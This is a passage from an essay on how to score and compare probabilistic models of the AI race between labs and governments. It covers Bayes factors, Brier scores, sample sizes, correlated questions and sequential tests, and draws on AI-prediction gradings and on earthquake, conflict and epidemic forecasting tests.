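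A model may learn from earlier results if the registration includes its updating rule. The family based on Gan's model gave a 50% chance that two labs would follow a third in slowing down. If they did, it gave about a 90% chance that they would do so again in the next similar event. If they follow both times, the family's log score should use 50% for the first event and 90% for the second.

The log score works well for conditional questions. Suppose a model gives a 45% chance to a new US chip restriction, and a 70% chance that China will respond if there is one. If both happen, the two log scores add up to the logarithm of 0.45 × 0.70, the probability that the model gave to both happening. If there is no restriction, the question about China is void, and the scorer uses only the 55% that the model gave to that result. This scoring is proper as long as the forecasts don't affect whether the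 condition comes about. If officials read the forecasts before deciding on the restriction, a modeller could gain by slanting them to discourage it, which would void a question that the model might get wrong.

### Hit counts and "on track"

A hit count gives a model one point each time it assigned more than 50% to what happened, and half a point for a tie. In the example, this gives racing an apparently clear lead of 2.5 to 1.5, although the Brier scores are almost level and the Bayes factor favours pacing. The count treats forecasts of 51% and 99% as the same. It also treats 10% and 30% as equally wrong about the 90-day stop, which discards the most informative of the four results. When events are rare, a model can score very well by always predicting that they won't happen.

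A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, but calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 50% each day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict which days will be rainy. Foster and Hart show that the Brier score is the sum of two parts, one for calibration and one for how well the forecaster separates days when rain is likely from days when it isn't. A race model that gave every lab the historical frequency of cutting corners might score well on calibration, but it wouldn't help us predict which lab will do so.

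Verdicts such as "on track" are vaguer still. They are hard to avoid when grading a scenario such as AI 2027 before its dates have passed, but they leave out how probable the events so far were under the scenario or any alternative. A modeller can do better by registering intermediate dates. The pause model described earlier gives a 17% chance that a lab will announce a pause by the end of June 2027, and a rival model that gives 4% for the whole year gives about 2% by then. If no lab has announced a pause by July, the Bayes factor in favour of the rival, which someone might well call "on track", is only 1.2, enough to move even odds to 54% for the rival.

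## How many resolved predictions are needed

A few resolved predictions are seldom enough to favour one race model strongly over another. The four invented events in the scoring example gave a Bayes factor of only 1.35, and half a year without a pause gave 1.2. The number of questions needed to reach a higher target, such as 20, depends mainly on how far apart the models' forecasts are. A factor of 20 takes someone from even odds to about 95% confidence.

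### The evidence in one question

Suppose two models give an event the probabilities p and q, and the first model is right. If the event happens, the log of the Bayes factor rises by ln(p/q). If it doesn't, the log changes by ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The average change per question is therefore

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and MacKay explains it in terms of betting. If a gambler trusts the first model and bets optimally against a bookmaker who sets fair odds from the second, the gambler's money is multiplied by the Bayes factor. D is the average growth per bet, on a log scale.

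If the questions are independent, the logs add up, so the expected log Bayes factor reaches ln 20 (about 3.0) after 3.0/D questions:

| First model (right) | Second model | D | Questions for an expected factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.339 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.081 | 37 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.020 | 149 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 184 |

When both forecasts are near 50%, D is roughly twice the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

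Rare events are slow because they usually don't happen, and a non-event barely separates the models. If the second model is the right one, the number of questions rises from 184 to 247. (A gap of three percentage points around 50% would be far worse, at more than 1,600 questions.)

### Why a significance test takes longer

The actual Bayes factor can fall short of 20 even when the expected factor is 20. If two models give forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 on each question, each result multiplies or divides the factor by 1.5, so a model must be eight results ahead to pass 20. After 37 questions, the right model is at least eight ahead slightly less than half the time. After about 72 questions, it has an 80% chance of being that far ahead, because it needs only 40 of the 72 results in its favor.

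A conventional significance test on the same forecasts takes far more questions. The first model's Brier score is better by 0.2 when the event happens and worse by 0.2 when it doesn't. If the first model is right, its average advantage is 0.04 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.196. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting this, the number of questions must be

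n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.196² ÷ 0.04² ≈ 188.

Both methods count the same wins and losses, but the Bayes factor needs fewer questions because it assumes that one of the two models is right. The significance test also has to rule out that they are equally wrong, which here would mean that every event has a 50% chance. If so, one model or the other would still be at least eight results ahead after 72 questions about 40% of the time. Keeping such false alarms to 5% requires a lead of about 27 results after 188 questions. If the first model is right, the typical Bayes factor after 188 questions is about four million.

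Race models are crude enough that competing models could well fail equally. A modeller can allow for this without a significance test by adding a baseline that always forecasts 50%. A model that correctly forecasts 60% on each question needs about 149 questions for an expected factor of 20 against that baseline, which is much closer to 188 than to 37.

### Luck and skill

Modellers can also calculate beforehand how large a difference in scores luck alone could produce. MacKay shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference between their mean Brier scores over N independent questions is at most δ/√N. For 100 questions and forecasts that differ by about 0.1, this limit is 0.01, so MacKay's rule of thumb is that a gap of more than 0.02 is good evidence of a real difference in skill. MacKay won a forecasting tournament on 64 World Cup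 matches by 0.002 and attributes the win to luck.

Even 100 questions may be too few to show which of two forecasters is better. Suppose one forecaster knows that every event has a 50% chance, and another is always wrong by 10 percentage points. MacKay calculates that the second has a 16% chance of getting the better Brier score over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports a similar result from simulations in which one forecaster knew every true probability. With 100 independent questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test found a significant difference less than half the time.

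A reader of that article asked whether a difference too small to detect with 100 questions matters. It could if the event is a catastrophe, because forecasts of 5% and 2% could justify very different policies, and 100 questions are too few to tell them apart. It perhaps doesn't matter for forecasts of 55% and 45%, since few governments would act differently on the two.

Luck has more effect on who wins a tournament when there are many contestants. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The most accurate forecaster knew every true probability, and the least accurate was typically off by 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won.

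The best forecasters make nearly identical forecasts, so they get nearly identical scores. Less accurate forecasters do worse on average, but their scores vary more, and out of a hundred or more, a few will happen to err toward what occurred. If all the true probabilities are 50%, a perfect forecaster always has a total Brier score of 25 over 100 questions. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% has an expected score of 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With hundreds of such people, at least one almost certainly will.

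The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made large errors, as the best race models surely do. Aldous also assumed that the contestants' errors were independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news. Still, a modeller who enters fifty versions of a model and announces the winner has probably found a lucky one.

### What real comparisons could separate

Larger gaps between forecasters' scores take fewer questions to detect. In Metaculus' contest for the second quarter of 2025, professionals led bots by 20 points over 93 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.4 to 28.6. That was enough to establish the lead, and I estimate that about 34 questions would have given an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large.

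The 1.25-point lead in spring 2026 was based on 99 questions, and its interval ran from −2.4 to 4.9, so Metaculus could not tell which team was better. Judging from the width of that interval, detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% probability would take about 1,700 questions.

Trends are even harder to establish. Over the four quarters up to mid-2025, the bots' measured deficit was 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points. Metaculus pointed out that the true deficit could have been about 15 points throughout, even though the bots appear to have gotten worse.

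Two tests with 64 questions each had opposite results. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system had a Brier score of 0.100 on 64 markets that had closed, against 0.111 for the market prices, and its developers could not distinguish the two statistically. In *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and the difference was significant. The gap was twice as large and also very consistent, since Metaculus had the better score on 48 of the 64 questions. (The analyst worked for Metaculus, and disclosed it.)

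Developers of AI forecasters use much larger sets of questions to detect small differences. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, compared systems on 1,417 questions, enough to detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions. No race modeller will have nearly that many resolved predictions.

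### When one event moves many questions

All of these figures assume independent questions, but race models are mostly tested on a handful of companies and two governments that react to the same news, so the questions are related. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would provide as much information as the related ones.

A formula for it follows from Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. Suppose there are T groups of b questions, any two questions in the same group have a correlation of r, and different groups are independent. If the variance of a single result is σ², the variance of the average is

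σ²(1 − r)/(bT) + σ²r/T.

Adding questions to each group shrinks the first term, but only adding groups shrinks the second. An average of n independent results has variance σ²/n, and setting the two equal gives

n = bT/(1 + (b − 1)r).

Sixty questions in six groups of ten, with a correlation of r = 0.3 between questions in the same group, are worth about 16 independent questions (60/3.7). Even with more questions per group, each group is worth at most 1/r, or about 3.3 independent questions, so the six groups together are worth at most 20.

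A correlation of 0.3 is not an extreme assumption. In the earlier simulation, each of two labs had a 28% chance of pausing and there was a 15% chance that both would pause, which implies a correlation of about 0.36.

More resolved predictions are needed when their outcomes are correlated, as in US presidential elections. Each election produces 51 results, counting the states and the District of Columbia, but a polling error or a late swing affects many of them at once. Grimmer and colleagues simulated elections from one forecaster's model, which made that forecaster right by construction, and counted how many elections it would take to distinguish it from four rivals. Using state-level Brier scores, it took 14 to 22 elections, which is 56 to 88 years and about 700 to 1,100 state results.

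The six signatures on the White House accord were not independent either. Suppose that in the summer of 2026 one model had given each of the six companies a 60% chance of signing a voluntary safety agreement by the end of the year, and a rival had given each 40%. Treating the signatures as independent would give a Bayes factor of 1.5⁶, or 11.4, when the evidence was closer to a single event with a factor of 1.5. A presidential election could similarly change the prospects for chip rules, safety laws and audits together.

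A hidden common cause can even make the best model lose to a worse one. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of events that all have the same probability, either 25% or 75%, with even odds on which. The right forecast for each event beforehand is 50%. But a forecaster who gives 50% for every event will nearly always lose to one who gave 25% for every event or one who gave 75%, depending on which probability was the true one. Over 60 events, the typical Bayes factor against the 50% forecaster would be about 2,600.

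This is uncomfortably close to the mixed region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the choice of equilibrium affects every lab. Registering joint probabilities solves the problem. If the 50% forecaster had registered "an even chance that all the events have a 25% probability and an even chance that they all have 75%", neither rival could have beaten that forecast by more than a factor of 2, because it would have put half its probability on each rival's forecast.

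Without joint probabilities, a scorer can give related questions less weight, as Metaculus does for some questions in its bot tournaments. Modellers should state in the registration which questions they are grouping and what correlation they assume. Otherwise they can decide afterwards that the questions their model got wrong were all one event.

### How many years this takes

A modeller who follows the five AI developers that signed the accord might ask 16 questions every six months:

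- whether each of the five weakens a listed safeguard (5 questions);
- whether each stops frontier training for at least 90 days (5);
- whether developers take two specified kinds of joint action (2);
- whether the United States and China each add two specified kinds of export restriction (4).

Thirty-two questions a year would be a large set for this subject. For example, the first half of the survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covered five benchmarks.

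The 32 questions are worth about 16 independent ones if each of the four classes in each half-year is a separate group, with a correlation of 0.3 between questions in the same group. They are worth about 6 if all the questions in a half-year form a single group with the same correlation. I expect the true number to be closer to 6 in a year like 2026, when one breach at Hugging Face led to a pause, a rewritten framework and a bill in Congress.

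| Forecasts and standard of evidence | Independent questions | Years at 16 a year | Years at 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 against 0.3, expected factor of 20 | 9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 against 0.4, expected factor of 20 | 37 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 0.6 against 0.4, 80% chance of a factor of 20 | 72 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 0.55 against 0.45, expected factor of 20 | 149 | 9 | 25 |
| 0.05 against 0.02, expected factor of 20 | 184 | 12 | 31 |
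| 0.6 against 0.4, significance test with 80% power | 188 | 12 | 31 |

These numbers are rough and are based on the assumption that the models disagree on every question. In Gan's model, the racing labs complete their takeoff in 18 months, so a six-year test could easily outlast the race. Only the test in the first row would finish soon enough to be much use to anyone who has to make a decision before the race ends.

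### Getting more out of each year

Larger disagreements between models reduce the number of questions needed by far the most. When two models give an event probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the number falls from 37 to 9. Modellers can run all the models on a long list of candidate events and keep those on which the forecasts differ most. The differences have to come from the models themselves, not from exaggerated forecasts.

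Forecasting quantities instead of yes-or-no events also reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose two models predict how many months a lab will go between major releases, and their forecasts are bell curves of the same width with different centres. If d is the distance between the centres in standard deviations, each result adds d²/2 to the expected log Bayes factor. If one model gives a 60% chance that the number will be above the midpoint between the centres and the other gives 40%, scoring only that yes-or-no question takes 37 questions, while scoring the number itself takes 23 for the same expected evidence.

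Predicting the number itself reduces the questions needed by much more when the yes-or-no question is about something rare. If one model gives a 5% chance that the number will exceed some high threshold and the other gives a 2% chance, the yes-or-no version takes 184 questions and the number itself takes only 36, because most of the results that count as "No" still contain information about which curve is better. This relies on the bell curves having roughly the right shape and on outsiders being able to see the number. Gan's research share would be ideal if labs published it.

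Adding more actors helps only a little if their outcomes are correlated. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, but at a correlation of 0.3, a group of twelve provides about as much information as 2.8 independent questions, compared with 2.3 for a group of five. Companies in other countries, with different laws and investors, would add more information than another Californian lab, but they may be too far behind for a model of front-runners to apply to them.

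It also helps to choose questions so that the racing model gives the higher probability on about half of them and the pacing model on the rest. Most forecasting questions resolve No, including 80% of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus' second-quarter tournament. If one model gives lower probabilities on every question, it will score well in a year when few of the events happen, even if its account of competition is wrong.

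### Generating questions automatically

Writing and checking hundreds of questions by hand is slow, and AI can now do most of it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a short text, such as a news article. AI agents search the web and propose up to seven questions about the text, other agents add resolution criteria, and others reject questions that are ambiguous, poor or hard to resolve.

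The system drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts and kept 1,499. AI agents resolved them about three months later. An expert checked 100 of them and found three that should have been annulled and four that the agents had resolved wrongly. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 96% of the questions were sound and about 95% of the resolutions were correct. At the expert's pace of 13 minutes per question, resolving the full set by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

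An error rate of 5% is tolerable. If the scorer allows for it, the number of questions needed to distinguish 0.6 from 0.4 rises from 37 to 46. But errors may be more common on the questions that race modellers care about, such as whether a safeguard has been quietly reworded. The agents had most trouble confirming that an obscure event, such as a small change to an official sanctions list, had *not* happened, because they tended to treat a lack of search results as proof.

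Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No. A question generator that draws on AI news will produce many of these, since labs and governments announce plans all the time. Competing race models would mostly make the same predictions on these questions, and would be right for reasons unrelated to the race.

A more fundamental problem is that race modellers are short of events, and such a system only produces more questions. It could write a hundred questions about the White House accord in an afternoon, but if their outcomes had a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth no more than 3.3 independent questions. Bosse and colleagues could use 1,499 questions because the questions covered Gaza, hurricanes, court cases and corn stocks, which race models don't predict.

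Faster cycles have the same limit. In *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025), Metaculus announced a series of two-week tournaments with automated questions. These tournaments suit developers who want quick feedback on a bot, but few labs change their safety policies in any given two weeks.

Modellers could instead enlarge the sample with past events, but whoever predicts them may already know the outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues that evaluations of AI forecasters are hard to trust because information about the outcomes leaks into them in many ways. Liptay and colleagues gave their AI systems only web pages saved before the outcomes, but Claude Opus 4.7 still appeared to use later knowledge from its training. A human modeller who has followed AI news since 2023 also can't forget that news when predicting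 past events.

### Checking the results as they arrive

Questions resolve one at a time, so modellers can save years by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Checking an ordinary significance test after every result would produce too many false alarms, but a Bayes factor comparing two models is safer. If the second model is right, the expected value of the Bayes factor in favour of the first is 1 at every stage, so the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks.

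With forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4, the test would stop when either model is eight results ahead. If one of the two is right, the test ends after 37 questions on average and picks the right model about 96% of the time. That average is about half the 72 questions that a fixed plan needs for an 80% chance. But the length varies a lot, and about one test in ten would still be undecided after 72 questions.

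The guarantee also depends on one of the models being right. If every event is a coin toss, one model will still eventually get eight results ahead, after 64 questions on average.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) removes that assumption. Its method produces a range for the average difference between two forecasters' scores and updates it after every result. With 95% probability, the range contains the true average at every point in time, so modellers can check it whenever they like and stop for any reason. The method works even if both forecasters are wrong and the world changes. It requires scores with a fixed maximum and minimum, so modellers can use it with the Brier score, but with the log score only if they impose a floor on probabilities.

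Some earlier methods that allow continual checking test whether one forecaster is at least as good as another at *every* moment. That claim is easy to reject, and rejecting it is not very interesting, because almost any race model will do better than a rival in some month. Choe and Ramdas compare the forecasters' average scores, which is what someone choosing between models usually wants to know.

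Tests that make these weaker assumptions take longer. For 0.6 against 0.4, even the best possible test of this type would take about 180 questions on average, close to the 188 for the fixed significance test. Choe and Ramdas applied their method to ten years of forecasts by the website FiveThirtyEight and by Las Vegas bookmakers, covering 25,165 baseball games. The bookmakers' advantage became clear only after about 10,000 games.

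Race modellers could plan a few formal checks, such as one every six months, instead of checking continually. *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs* (2026) shows how to calculate the chance of conclusive evidence at each planned check and the expected number of observations before stopping. *Informed Bayesian survival analysis* (2021) notes that a Bayes factor test can reach its last check without strong evidence for either side. The registration should therefore state that a Bayes factor between, say, 1/20 and 20 at the last check will count as inconclusive.

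### Comparing many families

If there are five equally likely families instead of two, a family favored over each of the other four by a factor of 20 reaches a probability of only 83%. Reaching 95% takes a factor of 76, which requires about 53 questions instead of 37 when that family assigns 0.6 and the others assign 0.4. With twenty families, it takes a factor of 361 and about 73 questions.

The number of resolved predictions needed rises slowly with the number of candidate models, because each question tests all of them at once. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proves that the number of independent events needed to find a nearly best forecaster grows only logarithmically with the number of forecasters, and that no method can avoid this growth.

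Significance tests also need more questions when there are more families to compare. Five families make ten pairs, and a modeller who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm can test each pair at the 0.5% level. For 0.6 against 0.4, this raises the number of questions needed from 188 to about 320.

Gaps in the models' coverage may be a bigger problem than the extra comparisons. A ranking of all five families on shared questions would have to exclude two events, a rival drawing close and a published warning, because at least one family makes no clear prediction about each event. Modellers could keep these events by comparing the families in pairs, with a separate set of questions for each pair.

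## What earlier forward tests of models have shown

Nobody seems to have scored a race model on registered forecasts yet, but people have graded several sets of dated predictions about AI. These gradings mostly cover AI capabilities, and few involve probabilities. Researchers in other fields have been testing rival models on future events for two decades, and those who model earthquakes, conflicts and epidemics have better methods and far more events to test against.

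### Gradings of AI predictions

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), by two people who helped write AI 2027, compares the scenario's first year with what happened. It estimates how fast each of 15 quantities moved relative to the scenario and concludes that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. Progress on a coding benchmark was much slower than predicted. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

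Very little of this concerned strategy, such as how a developer or government responds to a rival. Seven of the 15 quantities were about computing power, and most of the rest were about benchmarks, company finances and how much AI speeds up research.

The result that matters most for race models was in the written commentary. The scenario put other companies 3 to 9 months behind its fictional leader, but the authors judged the real lead among top American developers to be 0 to 2 months. In several race models, a gap that small changes what the leader does. (A reader objected that the authors had not said which company was in the lead.)

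By August, the AI Futures Project could also grade some predictions about actions. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 and gives priority to acquiring computing power. The group counted this as a miss because "we probably would have heard by now". The scenario's leading lab had also secured itself against organised cybercriminals, and the group doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had done so. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was nearly right, since one analysis put the gap at seven months. The scenario therefore predicted the state of the race better than the actions of those in it, though two misses are far too few to establish a pattern.

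The authors were open about their methods and sometimes hard on themselves. But people who grade their own predictions have to make choices that affect the grade:

- **Which average to use.** Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while taking the 15 items one by one gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred categories because they thought computing power shouldn't count for nearly half.
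- **Which version of the prediction to grade.** The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- **Which starting point to use.** After a trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found that AI tools had slowed programmers down, the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. This reduced the grade even though AI had become more helpful during the year. One of them later wrote in a comment at the AI Futures Project that the result was "arguably" too harsh.
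- **Which predictions to keep.** The August grading put progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, but it left out older predictions. These included the disappointing benchmark score as well as some on computing power, which had mostly been on pace.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. If METR is right, they calculated, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the change from "behind" to "ahead" reflects new information about AI, and part comes from using a different measure. If the authors had registered the measures, starting values and averaging method in 2025, readers could tell how much of the change came from each.

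An outside grader removes the conflict of interest. The person who runs *AI 2027 Tracker* has no connection with the scenario's authors and publishes the evidence for and against each verdict. But its six possible verdicts include "Ahead" and "On Track", which are too vague to score.

Outside graders can also disagree about what a prediction meant. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and he expected the US government to start its own AGI project. A scorecard two years later listed eight of the essay's claims, with three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The claim graded wrong was that open-source AI would fade. By 2026 the best open Chinese models were three to six months behind the leaders. But the claim was right if Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models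 would stay private.

*How did Leopold do*, a separate evaluation from March 2026, identifies a different failure as the clearest. Aschenbrenner had predicted AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate was $60 billion. When a commenter argued that this was not so bad, the grader agreed and softened the wording. The claim about the government project, which is of most interest to race modellers, is still unresolved.

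The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the next edition grades. The authors graded 33 of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. They never edit the original wording, and they publish a reason for every verdict.

But this hit count can't establish how good the forecasts were, because the published record doesn't show how sure the authors were of each prediction. Suppose we count partial hits as failures. If the authors had been 90% sure of every prediction, their mean Brier score would be 0.43, which is terrible. If they had been 50% sure of each, it would be 0.25, which might be a good result for events as unusual as many of these were.

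The record also has few predictions about governments. A breakdown of the predictions made up to 2024 includes ten on policy or geopolitics, with four hits, three partial hits and three misses. One prediction from 2018 shows what dated probabilities would add. It was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. Its authors graded it as a miss, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. A forecast such as 10% within one year and 40% within four would have lost little in its 2019 score and gained in 2022.

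One set of AI forecasts, from a survey analysed by Epoch AI, did include probabilities. In it, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025, and four of the questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for a particular danger. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings, giving the median forecasts a mean Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework. Race modellers might have found that removal more interesting than a higher rating.

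The same people were close on most of the benchmarks, but they expected three leading developers to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. So the record on capability benchmarks is fairly good, the record on money is mixed, and there is hardly any record on strategy.

### Earthquake models and an independent testing centre

In 2000, a group of seismologists began preparing a test of earthquake models for California. They encouraged one another to submit different models, hoping to learn more from a competition than from a consensus, according to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013).

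Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, describe a test of earthquake forecasts. The organisers divided the state and its surroundings into cells 0.1 degrees wide. For each cell and each 0.1 step in magnitude, each modeller gave the number of earthquakes expected from the start of 2006 to the end of 2010. The group finished its 19 forecasts before the period began and could not change them afterwards.

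An independent testing centre, run by the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, scored the modellers' forecasts using earthquake data from an outside source. It kept the original data, so later corrections to the earthquake catalogue could not change the result. Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013) report in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* that the group had specified the data source, the processing and the proposed scores as part of the experiment. Similar rules would have settled the choices that affected AI 2027's grade before anyone knew the outcomes.

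During the five years, 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more struck the test area (Sachs, 2012). *First results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models experiment* (Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) found partway through the test that most of the models were consistent with the data and that one model was best at forecasting the distribution of earthquakes. *Prospective Evaluation of Multiplicative Hybrid Earthquake Forecast Models for California* (2021) reports that a model by Helmstetter and colleagues was the most informative at the end of the test. This fairly simple model smooths the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more since 1981 into a map of future risk.

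Most models were consistent with the data, but that is weak evidence that they forecast well. A model passes the consistency test if the real earthquakes were plausible under it, so a vague forecast passes easily. Only a direct comparison could show which model was best. Similarly, a race modeller who says that nothing the labs have done contradicts their model is claiming only that it has passed a consistency test, which rival models have probably passed too.

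Thirty-one earthquakes were enough to identify a leading model partly because each had a place and a size. Suppose two models forecast the same total number of earthquakes, but one gave twice as high a rate as the other wherever an earthquake struck. After five earthquakes, the likelihood ratio would be 32 to 1 in its favour. Race modellers can get some of this benefit by forecasting *which* developer will next weaken a safeguard, not only whether one will.

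Strader and colleagues scored the same forecasts on 2011 to 2015. Several models that had forecast about the right number of earthquakes in the first five years forecast too many for the next five, including Helmstetter's, which had won the first test. Helmstetter's model still did better than two from the United States Geological Survey, which combine geophysical data with expert opinion. The first five years of data were enough to identify a leading model, but not to show that its total could be badly wrong. In Italy, modellers lodged 18 five-year and ten-year forecasts in 2009, and *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) discusses the same trade-off between getting robust results and keeping the test short.

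Race modellers would need few resources to copy the testing centre. A forecasting platform, or a research group with no model being tested, could store the forecasts, appoint the coders and run the scoring program. The modellers would then have no say in judging whether a new safety framework is weaker than the old one.

### Conflict models and the forecast of no change

VIEWS, a project run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, has held two contests in forecasting deaths from armed conflict. In the first, teams predicted the change in the number of deaths. Most of the models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change, according to Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of war in previously peaceful places, where a warning would be most useful.

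Part of the problem was the question. In 87% of cases, a country has no deaths from armed conflict in a given month, so the best single guess for a peaceful country is usually close to zero, even when there is some risk of war. Averages also hide this risk, because an average of 1.2 deaths could mean a 1% chance of 120 deaths or a near-certainty of one or two, and a government would want to know which it faces.

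In the second contest, teams therefore had to forecast the whole range of possible death tolls. Each team could submit up to 1,000 simulated values for each country and month, and the organisers scored the resulting distribution. Thirteen teams made 24 contributions for July 2024 to June 2025, though the Oslo institute PRIO (2024) counts 23 unique models. The organisers stored the forecasts securely until they knew the outcomes, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), a paper on one of the entries. They also displayed the forecasts on a public website, so no team could withdraw a bad one unnoticed.

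A year of monthly forecasts for nearly 200 countries can be scored against more than 2,000 outcomes. At the usual rate, only about 300 of these would involve any deaths, and many of those would be successive months of the same wars. Hegre and colleagues thought one year was too little data because scores vary a lot between periods, so the organisers also asked for forecasts of each year from 2018 to 2023, made with data from before that year.

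Those extra forecasts are weaker evidence because the modellers already knew roughly what had happened. Strader and colleagues call such tests "pseudo-prospective" and don't consider them rigorous. A race modeller could test a model this way on 2024 and 2025 to check for mistakes, but should report those scores separately.

Teams sent in their first abstracts in June 2023, and the organisers planned to publish the full evaluation in autumn 2025. So a one-year test took more than two years, even with an established source of data and a team that had done it before.

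The first contest also suggests a baseline for race models, which is to predict that every developer and government will carry on as it did last year. Most of the conflict models scored worse than this kind of no-change forecast, and nobody knows yet whether race models would do better.

### Epidemic models and wrong assumptions

Epidemic modellers distinguish forecasts of what *will* happen from projections of what *would* happen under certain conditions. Race models mostly produce projections. A projection can miss the actual outcome because its conditions never held or because the model was wrong, and a score based only on the size of the miss doesn't distinguish these causes.

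Between February 2021 and November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Four to nine teams took part in each round. After the first round, each team modeled four scenarios, which usually paired a low or high value of one uncertain condition, such as vaccine uptake, with a low or high value of another, such as how easily a variant spreads.

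Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, first checked the conditions that the scenarios had assumed. For 14 of the 19 they had data on, the real value lay between the low and high assumptions at least most of the time. But new variants made the assumptions out of date in seven of the 14 rounds, after 22 weeks on average. Howerton and colleagues removed the weeks after an unexpected variant took over, and the scenarios furthest from reality, then judged the models on the remaining 31% of scenario-weeks.

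The models were overconfident even then. For a typical model, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time contained it about 40% of the time. The hub combined the models by averaging the teams' probabilities, leaving out the highest and lowest values, and the combined range contained the true value about 80% of the time. The combined projection beat a forecast of no change by 39% to 58%, depending on what the teams were predicting, and was among the three best in 39 of 42 comparisons. However, it showed growth in only 24% of the periods in which the epidemic was growing.

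Checking the conditions separately also showed where some of the errors came from. The teams' assumptions about how easily the Delta variant spreads were about right, but their projections of the Delta wave were the worst of all. Howerton and colleagues attributed this to several factors outside the scenarios, including how fast vaccine protection faded and how people behaved during a lull. Some projections also succeeded by luck, since in 43% of comparisons the most accurate projections were not the ones whose assumptions were closest to reality.

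AI 2027 was wrong about how close the race was. A race model that took its assumed lead of 3 to 9 months from that scenario could have forecast the wrong behaviour for 2026 even if its account of competition was right. To guard against this, a race modeller could register separate forecasts for a lead of under two months and a lead of over six, with rules for deciding afterwards which condition held.

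Howerton and colleagues admit that choosing the relevant weeks after the fact may have made the projections look more accurate than they were. They suggest that modellers could instead rerun their models with the conditions that actually occurred. A race modeller who had deposited the code could easily do this, though the new score should supplement the original, not replace it.

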